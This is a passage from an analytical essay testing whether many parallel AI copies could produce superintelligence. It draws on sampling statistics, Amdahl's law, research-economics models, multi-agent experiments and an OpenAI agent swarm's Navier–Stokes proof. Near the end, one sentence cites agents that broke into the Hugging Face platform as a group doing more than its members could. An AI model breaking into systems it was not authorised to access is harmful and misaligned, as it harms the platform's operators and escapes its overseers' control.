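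This calculation holds only if a test catches every serious mistake and retries don't all fail for the same reason. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. A restored copy will therefore often repeat the same mistake. Reliable tests exist for much of software and mathematics, but METR found in its 2025 paper that agents struggled where feedback was unclear. Without a way to detect errors, an agent that never stops may just spend longer building on an early mistake.

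### Power, hardware and owners

Even a copy that could run forever needs electricity, working chips and somebody willing to pay for them. AI companies regularly retire older models, partly because newer ones make better use of the same hardware. When a company retires a model, every instance of it that the company runs stops. The company may keep the weights, but a stored model does nothing and can be deleted. Models with published weights are harder to retire, since anyone with a downloaded copy and enough hardware can keep running them.

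## Why a million copies may not do a million times the work

The fifth premise is that many fast copies add up to far more capability than any human organisation has. A million copies can translate a million letters about as quickly as one copy translates one, because each letter is a separate task. But the scenario's boldest claims are about single large problems, such as curing a disease or designing a better AI, where extra workers usually help less.

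### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and hope that one of them solves it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

*chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt solves the problem, is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 percent. When *p* is one in a million, a million attempts would raise the chance from almost zero to 63 percent. They would add almost nothing when *p* is 10 percent, because 50 attempts are nearly always enough, and they would rarely help when *p* is one in a billion.

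The formula is usually too optimistic because it assumes that every task has the same chance of success. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested an open model on real software faults reported on GitHub. The model fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250 attempts each, which beat the best single-attempt system of the time. If each attempt had had a 15.9 percent chance of success on every fault, 25 attempts would have fixed nearly 99 percent. Repetition helped less than that because some faults were easy for the model and others were almost hopeless, even with many attempts.

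*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula, applied to an average *p*, always overstates the result when problems differ in difficulty. If the difficulties follow a common statistical pattern, halving the unsolved share requires multiplying the total number of attempts by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, a million attempts halve the unsolved share only about six times. Problems with a *p* of zero remain unsolved however many copies run. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the older Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

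Newer models also improve slowly on hard problems as spending rises. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a sample of 100 on a budget of $200 per conjecture. Across the models, the share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. The extra money paid for longer runs by one agent, so this doesn't directly measure the value of more copies. If the trend held, resolving the other 56 would take about 400,000 times the budget, or $80 million per conjecture.

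### Recognising the right answer

A correct answer among a million attempts is useful only if somebody can identify it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that the formula for repeated attempts depends almost entirely on the attempts being independent and the selection among them being perfect.

Some fields have automatic checkers. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 244 competition theorems, using the program Lean to check its proofs. The model proved 55.7 percent with one attempt each and 71.7 percent with five. It then received Lean's error messages and continued from the parts of failed proofs that Lean had accepted, which raised the share to 86.9 percent. Making many further attempts without the messages cost more than twice as much as this search and reached only 72.5 percent. The model therefore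 gained much more from learning about its failures than from trying again. But a copy can't learn from an attempt that hasn't finished, so this kind of improvement happens in sequence.

Most work has no such checker, so a common substitute is a vote, which selects the most frequent answer. Suppose a single copy gives the right answer to a question 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. A vote among a million copies will almost certainly select the wrong answer. Bay and Yearick examined this problem using records of a small model's 256 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent of the problems, but the most frequent answer was right on only 45 percent, and attempts after the first 64 made little difference to the vote.

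Brown and colleagues found a similar gap with a larger model. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of maths problems with at least one right answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the share for which the best selection method chose a right answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in agents that write code and use tools, and even a stronger model acting as judge could not close it.

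The models in these tests are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may judge answers better. But adding copies can't raise the accuracy of a vote above its limit.

### When copies make the same mistakes

Attempts by copies of one model don't affect one another, but they all share the same bias, like throws of a loaded die. Groups of people partly avoid this because their members have different training and experience.

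Combining different AI models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

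Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information a group of similar respondents provides, which Bay and Yearick apply to AI models:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of respondents and ρ is the correlation between them. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1 ÷ ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.77, the average forecast of a million such models would be no more accurate than the average of 1.3 independent forecasters. A million people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to five independent forecasters, so the limit is low for human crowds too. The formula applies only to averages of estimates, and doesn't limit the chance that one copy finds a solution that a checker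 can confirm.

### Amdahl's law

Copies can also divide a job instead of all attempting the whole of it. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that the indivisible part of a job then limits how fast the whole can go. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies his law to scientific progress:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ S)*

The variable *f* is the share of the work that can go faster, and *S* is how many times faster it goes. If AI does 40 percent of a project 90 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.65 times faster.

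Suppose that 99 percent of a job divides perfectly among any number of workers and 1 percent has to happen in sequence. A hundred workers finish it about 50 times faster than one worker, and a million finish it 100 times faster, so the last 999,900 workers only double the speed. If the job would take one worker a century, a million workers would finish the divisible part in under an hour and then wait a year for the rest. They could work half a million times faster than one worker only if the sequential part were no more than one millionth of the job.

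Much intellectual work requires a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that more parallel computation alone isn't enough for reasoning, decision making or predicting how physical systems change. For example, to work out where billiard balls will be after their hundredth collision, one ordinarily has to work out the ninety-ninth first. Running each copy faster gets through the steps sooner, but adding copies doesn't, so an operator with this kind of problem might prefer a thousand fast copies to hundreds of thousands of slow ones on the same chips.

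Amdahl's law limits how soon a job of fixed size can be finished, but it doesn't determine how many jobs a million copies could do side by side. A drug company with a thousand times as many chemists probably wouldn't develop its next drug a thousand times sooner, but it could investigate many more compounds in the same period. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a related model in which AI's effect on research depends on its share of the tasks, its productivity at them and the remaining bottlenecks.

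### Diminishing returns to researchers

Economists usually describe research with a smoother equation, in which each extra researcher adds something, but less than the one before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses a version of it for automated researchers:

*rate of progress = c × A^(1 − β) × L^λ*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. β (beta) represents how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and the power λ (lambda) represents how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and a million researchers make progress a thousand times as fast as one. If λ is 0.3, a million researchers are only about 63 times as fast as one.

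The following table shows how many times faster than one worker a group would be under each assumption.

| Workers | Amdahl's law, 1% sequential | Research, λ = 0.5 | Research, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 63 |

Economists estimate the returns to research mostly from history, by comparing the growth in research effort with the pace of progress in a field. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* offers such estimates for software. It is hard to isolate λ this way, because steady trends can be used to estimate only the ratio λ ÷ β. If technology and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that technology's growth rate is λ ÷ β times that of the researchers.

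The central values in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* imply a ratio of about 1.39. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 gives that ratio, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.36. Both pairs describe the same steady past, but if the number of researchers suddenly grew a millionfold, progress would at first go a million times faster under the first pair and a thousand times faster under the second. To tell the pairs apart, economists need cases where research effort changed abruptly, or have to rely on researchers' guesses about what a larger team would achieve. The values 0.5 and 0.3 are therefore better read as plausible assumptions than as measurements.

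Even the initial jump would fade if the number of copies stayed the same, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a fixed population of automated AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth, however capable each one becomes. Efficiency gains increase the population by letting the same hardware run more copies.

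### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

The economists' equation implausibly implies that, despite diminishing returns, enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. With λ at 0.5, about 2.8 billion times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes.

In July 2026, Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, proposed a correction based on the difference between making goods and making discoveries (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice, but two research teams that do the same things only make the same discovery twice. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the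 results.

Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. Productivity won't double within ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the project. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

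Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and treats them as a separate input to research:

*effective research input = the smaller of (research inputs available, research inputs that parallelization technology can use)*

One of his examples is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents, which lets a single project make good use of more computing power. Suppose a company has 1,000 automated researchers on one project and can use all of them productively. If the number it can run grows tenfold a year but the ceiling on how many it can use only doubles, then after six years it could run a billion but use only 64,000, and the rest would add nothing to the project.

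This matters most for forecasts in which AI systems improve the algorithms that run them, so that the same chips support ever more researchers. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer to do so.
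- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell shows that AI research could not avoid the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once, however much hardware it had. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a store that held them all. Researchers must therefore choose which experiments to run, and they need the results of earlier experiments to do so.

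Each experiment also involves many successive training steps. Extra chips can run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten the sequence of steps within each one. The other bottleneck Trammell describes is coordination. A million automated researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread themselves across promising directions and fit their findings together. Finding better ways to coordinate is also a research problem, with the same limits on how many researchers can work on it at once.

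The model's weakness is that nobody knows where the ceiling is or how fast it rises. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in putting more of them to work. If so, people seldom reached the ceiling, and history offers little evidence about it. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and argues only that the evidence usually cited for one is incomplete. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. But by Trammell's account, no growth model before his included parallelization technology.

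### What copies could do better than people

Trammell thinks switching from human to automated researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, because copies start with shared knowledge and need no onboarding. He adds that AI systems presumably won't leave to start competing companies, and that each copy's judgement about which experiments to try might improve much faster than a person's.

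Faster communication doesn't remove the need for organisation. Ten workers form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and a million form almost 500 billion. If a million copies each wrote 100 tokens a second, a copy that tried to follow all of them would fill a million-token context in a hundredth of a second. The copies would need to divide into teams to some degree and pass summaries between them, as a large company does.

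Human organisations can also do things that no member could do alone. Companies regularly design and build airliners, for example. Such organisations are the natural precedent for the collectives that Genewein and colleagues list among the routes to ASI.

Philosophers use the term "group agent" for a group that pursues goals and forms judgements of its own, which can differ from those of its members. Imagine a board of three that will launch a product only if it is both safe and affordable. One member thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unsafe. If they vote on the two questions separately, each passes by two to one and the launch goes ahead. If they vote directly on the launch, it fails by two to one. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the voting procedure.

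A collective's ability therefore depends on its structure and on the number and quality of its members. This favours AI to some extent, since engineers could test thousands of ways to organise the same copies, which no company can do with its staff. But the board's result depends on disagreement. A million copies with the same weights and information would mostly agree, so their collective judgement would be close to that of a single copy.

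### Sameness and collective stupidity

Copies of today's models do seem to give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, but in 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

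Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison is unfair, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a style. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity in 20 to 32 percent of cases, and pairs from the original study did so only two to three times as often. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. But when they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

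Large numbers partly make up for this. An idea that only one copy in 10,000 would propose should turn up about a hundred times among a million copies. But in a field without a reliable checker, somebody would have to notice it among about 999,900 more conventional proposals.

Trammell thinks the lack of variety among copies severely limits them for now. He writes that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. He expects developers to overcome this eventually and build teams more diverse than any human one, because they can alter an artificial network far more freely than a human brain.

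The network scientist Petter Holme doubts the whole comparison with human groups. His blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* replies to an essay in Science by James Evans and colleagues. Holme takes the opposing argument to be that people together solve problems no individual could, so AI agents that interact socially will do the same. He answers that groups can also make their members stupider, as public debates about AI show daily. Collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present state of knowledge and now be in balance with collective stupidity. If so, AI agents trained on this knowledge might not get much further either.

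Holme offers this as a possibility, but his evidence is thin. He cites the falling returns to academic science, but in the economists' equation, those returns fall because the remaining ideas are harder to find. His better point is that AI collectives need not resemble human society, so analogies with it prove little. That weakens both the appeal to successful companies and the fear that a million agents would behave like a very large committee.

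Trammell proposes an experiment that would depend less on such analogies. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. The fixed period would help separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination tools could raise that size.

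## What experiments with large groups of agents have found

Nobody seems to have run Trammell's experiment with thousands of agents, but smaller and less controlled tests bear on the same question.

### Small teams on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Every combination had the same instructions, tools and total budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. There were four kinds of team:

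- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also message each other.

The table shows the average share of tasks completed by a single agent and by the best and worst kinds of team.

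| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Software faults | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

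In relative terms, the results range from a gain of 81 percent in finance to a loss of 70 percent in Minecraft. The average over all benchmarks and teams was a loss of 0.3 percent. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations. Crafting in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short chain of steps. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, and used much of its budget on messages between them.

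How well one agent did alone was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Where a single agent already completed more than about 45 percent of the tasks, extra agents usually made the result worse, because there was too little room for improvement to outweigh the added work of coordination. Kim and colleagues tested this threshold on 16 model-benchmark pairs from the software and command-line tasks, and it correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in 2026.

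That caution is justified because the office tasks are an exception to the rule. A single agent completed 63 percent of them, and a debating team still did slightly better. The software and command-line tests also used only 20 tasks per combination, so each score could be off by about 20 percentage points. More tasks will pass the threshold as models improve, but the scenario is mostly about problems that no single agent can yet solve, and under the rule teams could still help with those.

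Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they limit what it can show about the scenario. An average trial used only 4,800 tokens, which the members of a team had to share, whereas in the scenario each new copy comes with its own computing power. Some of the losses probably came from agents running short of tokens, which an operator with enough chips could avoid.

The teams were also small, most with no more than four agents and the largest with nine. In a separate test of team size, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while a centralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The number of turns, each a round of reasoning and response, rose faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a curve fitted to the results predicts 157 for a team of ten. Kim and colleagues suspect this growth in turns would be a serious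 barrier for larger groups, but leave the question open.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar optimum for agents that build web applications. Agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the tokens per agent and the total rose. This measures efficiency, though, and a company in a hurry might pay for a less efficient team.

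### A society of two million agents

MoltBook is a social network for AI agents, with more than two million accounts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to find out whether a very large group becomes more capable than its members without anyone organising it. They defined collective intelligence by an inequality:

*g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > the largest fᵢ(x)*

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent *i* produces alone on problem *x*, *I* is how the agents interact, and *g* is what the group produces. The group shows collective intelligence if it does better than its best member without a preset hierarchy or procedure.

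The researchers ran accounts that looked like ordinary agents and posted three kinds of problem. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. More than 98 percent of these posts received no comments, and only 0.19 percent received a correct answer. Two of the models that commonly power MoltBook's agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0 and 15.7 percent of the questions correctly on their own.

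Of the 35 questions that did attract comments, 11.4 percent received at least one correct comment, but the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on only 8.6 percent. Three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise or expressions of interest. When nine models received the discussions as extra reading, with explicit answers removed, three did better on the questions and five did worse.

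The second kind of problem was school arithmetic, with the necessary facts spread across several comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply. Agents tried to solve the problem in 12 comments and were right in 11. In the third kind, agents only had to post the next number in a count. Of 50 such posts, 35 got no reply, and 6 of the 17 comments on the others continued the count correctly.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence, and the evidence is strong for this kind of group. But the arithmetic results suggest that the agents could combine information when they replied, and nobody had given them a common goal or any reason to reply. A company running a million copies would assign them work, so MoltBook is a poor model of Amodei's country of geniuses. It is better evidence against the idea that crowds of agents will organise themselves spontaneously.

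### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, a much better organised group solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

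OpenAI's agents proved that the flow can break down. Their proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force to it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the run. Since August 28, OpenAI had been training a new internal model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems. They set the new model to work on all the open Millennium Problems and a few other important problems.

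The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, gave different groups different versions of a problem, and let agents message others in their own group. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two are true if the flow always stays smooth, and the other two are true if it can break down. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups, so nobody had to guess the answer in advance.

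The agents first succeeded on an easier problem about the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes for fluids without viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion). Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that these equations can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium Problems, and gave them the Euler solution.

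People kept steering the work after that. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems fair.

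The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens during the Navier–Stokes work. If 10,000 agents split this work equally over the 88 hours, each wrote 13 million tokens, at about 41 a second, and sent 270 messages, or about three an hour. They sent about one message per 48,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short book. The agents therefore did most of their work alone, which may be how such a large group kept communication overhead low.

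OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

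### The dispute over credit

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been working on the problem together. In a statement quoted in the article, Buckmaster alleged that word of their method had reached OpenAI and that researchers there had used a model to finish the proof with a single prompt.

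OpenAI denies this. It accepts that the rumour that prompted its effort turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release. After checking its own proof, OpenAI contacted them to offer a joint announcement and learned that they had solved a different problem, the Euler equations with an outside force. It acknowledges that they got that result first and says the proofs differ significantly. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out.

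For Axios, the main question is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The dispute also matters for judging the agents, because they didn't have to find any ideas that reached them from people, by whatever route. The proof is correct regardless of who had the ideas first.

### More agents or a better model

The run succeeded with 10,000 agents, but OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the same model with fewer agents, and none by 10,000 copies of an older model. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell how many agents were necessary or how much of the success came from the number of agents.

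The model seems to have mattered a lot. OpenAI launched the effort partly because the model's performance had jumped, and it switched to an even better version during the run. A group of only about 100 agents solved the Euler problem, which surprised the company. Extra agents can't fully explain the result, because OpenAI initially assigned groups to all the open Millennium Problems and reports solving only one.

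Other details suggest that having many agents helped. OpenAI could try all four versions of the problem at once and encourage many approaches, then combine the best ideas from groups that had worked separately. The 10,000 agents could put in up to 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for the Euler proof. But Navier–Stokes was a harder problem and its agents started with the Euler solution, so this ratio doesn't measure how many agents it needed. Part of the work was also sequential, since the Euler proof had to come first.

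The clearest benefit was the time saved. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. It might need far fewer tokens, though, because it wouldn't repeat other agents' work.

### What ten times as many agents are worth

Toby Ord has estimated how much work a group of agents loses in this way. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the main results of Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling*. Ord compares a swarm, meaning a group of agents working in parallel on one task, with a single agent that is allowed to write more:

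*gain = n^λ*

Making the swarm *n* times as large improves performance as much as giving a single agent n^λ times as many tokens. λ is the same kind of quantity as in the economists' research equation, but Ord could estimate it for agents from data. He finds that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

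In one of Ord's examples, a swarm of four agents used twice as many tokens in total as a single agent with the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore wrote half as much as the single agent, and working in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. This corresponds to a λ of 0.5. Ord concludes that the main reason to use a swarm is speed.

The loss grows with the size of the group. At Ord's rates, a million agents would achieve as much as one agent using about 730 to 16,000 times the tokens each of them uses. For the 10,000 agents of the Navier–Stokes run, the multiple would be 81 to 625, so a single agent would have needed between ten months and six years to do what they did in 88 hours. The estimate for that run is rough because it extends the formula to a group 2,500 times as large as the one in Ord's example.

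It also assumes that a single agent could keep going for that long. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord notes that the usual single-agent curves stop before the agent fills its context, which is about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the context is full, the agent has to keep condensing its earlier work, and he guesses that further tokens would help less. By the calculation above, a single agent on the Navier–Stokes problem would have written between one and eight billion tokens and condensed its work at least a thousand times. On very long tasks, swarms may therefore do better relative to single agents than the formula predicts.

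A swarm can even use fewer tokens than one agent. The company Doubleword had a swarm of Kimi K2.6 agents read a large collection of files, with each file going to only one agent. The swarm used 5.6 million tokens, or 2.3 times the length of the collection. A single Claude Opus agent was on course to use about 300 million, because at every step it had to send its growing transcript to the model again. Doubleword sells access to the swarm's model and stopped the single agent after about 7 percent of the job, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but resending a growing transcript does increase token use.

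Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Clark observes that swarms seem to lose about as much to duplicated effort as human teams do. However, Ord's λ describes performance on given tasks, while the economists' λ describes the progress of a whole field. The two could differ if agents that cooperate well on a given task are worse at choosing which questions to study.

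### Speed and ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that using more agents helps solve problems sooner but argues that it helps much less with solving harder problems. He finds that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

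Naam's main evidence is a pair of charts comparing the gains from extra agents in experiments with the gains assumed in economic models of an intelligence explosion. The first chart covers up to 100 agents, and the second up to a billion. To put the curves on one scale, Naam sets each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit. By a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than the experimental ones.

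Simple arithmetic shows how such a gap arises. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount to a score, going from one agent to a billion adds nine times as much as going from one to ten. Under the economists' equation with a λ of 0.5, it adds about 14,600 times as much. But the equation gives the speed of research, which has no upper limit, while a benchmark score can't go above 100 percent and so has to level off. The charts therefore support the claim that extra agents rarely solve much harder problems better than they support the claim that a billion researchers would do little more research than ten.

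Naam's more direct evidence about research comes from an earlier essay, in which he found that OpenAI's researchers had increased their token use 124-fold but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. That is a very small increase for so much more AI work, even though the extra tokens may have improved the experiments instead of adding to them, and experiments also need chips, which more agents don't supply.

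Naam's and Ord's conclusions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Ord measures a swarm by how many tokens a single agent would need to match it, but a single agent gets diminishing returns from extra tokens. In Adamczewski's test on open conjectures, ten times the spending resolved about ten percentage points more of them. If that trend held, and a million agents matched one agent with 730 to 16,000 times as many tokens, they would resolve about 29 to 42 percentage points more of the conjectures than one agent would. That would be an impressive gain in mathematics, but far less than a millionfold one.

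Results in simulations also depend on how success is measured. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Chai scores a swarm by the share of steps it finishes, which matters to a company that wants to test every part of a program. Chai also scores it by the value of the best step it reaches, which matters to a company that wants the best possible design. Doubling the number of agents might nearly double the number of steps finished without producing a better design.

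Naam says that he would like more experimental data and that the returns could change. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who republished the essay, isn't sure how much the argument matters while the models themselves keep improving. A few copies of next year's model may produce a breakthrough that a million copies of this year's can't.

### Training agents to work together

These results may underestimate what groups of agents could do, because most come from models that had little or no training in teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that early multi-agent products needed hardly any coordination. Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro ran several instances on the same task, and Claude's research tool gave its agents separate subtasks. Coding agents need more coordination, because several may edit the same files and undo one another's changes.

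Software projects have tested how well agents cooperate without being trained to. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the coding company Cursor had a large swarm build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". Cursor later redesigned its system and tried again to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone, a task the first swarm had struggled with.

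Developers have begun to train agents directly for teamwork. Doubleword describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in early 2026, to coordinate specialised agents that it creates and runs in parallel. *s³* (2026) applies cooperative reinforcement learning to swarms, so that agents practise as a group. Researchers had used similar methods for years to teach simpler programs to communicate. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), kashif, mhassanch and colleagues published instructions for training small models to communicate in a swarm for about $50. They warn that such systems are hard to get working, because each added agent changes what the others read and how much budget they have.

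Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he had expected people to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. He now thinks that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". The Navier–Stokes run only partly supports this view, because people chose the groups' tasks and decided when to combine their ideas. Clark also expects swarms to become more useful as coordination improves, and cites the agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform as a group that achieved more than its members could have separately.

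Better teamwork would raise λ and reduce duplicated effort, but it wouldn't remove the sequential steps that Amdahl's law describes. Training agents to work together in very large groups is also expensive. One attempt on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run costs about $6.5 million at public prices, and reinforcement learning usually takes thousands of attempts. Developers will therefore probably train agents in small groups and hope that what the agents learn in a team of ten still works in a team of ten thousand.

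## Whether more computing power yields more intelligence

A developer with more computing power can run more copies of a model or train a better one. The scenario's sixth premise depends on how much a model improves with many times more computing power, and on whether improved models speed up the next improvement.

### What scaling laws predict

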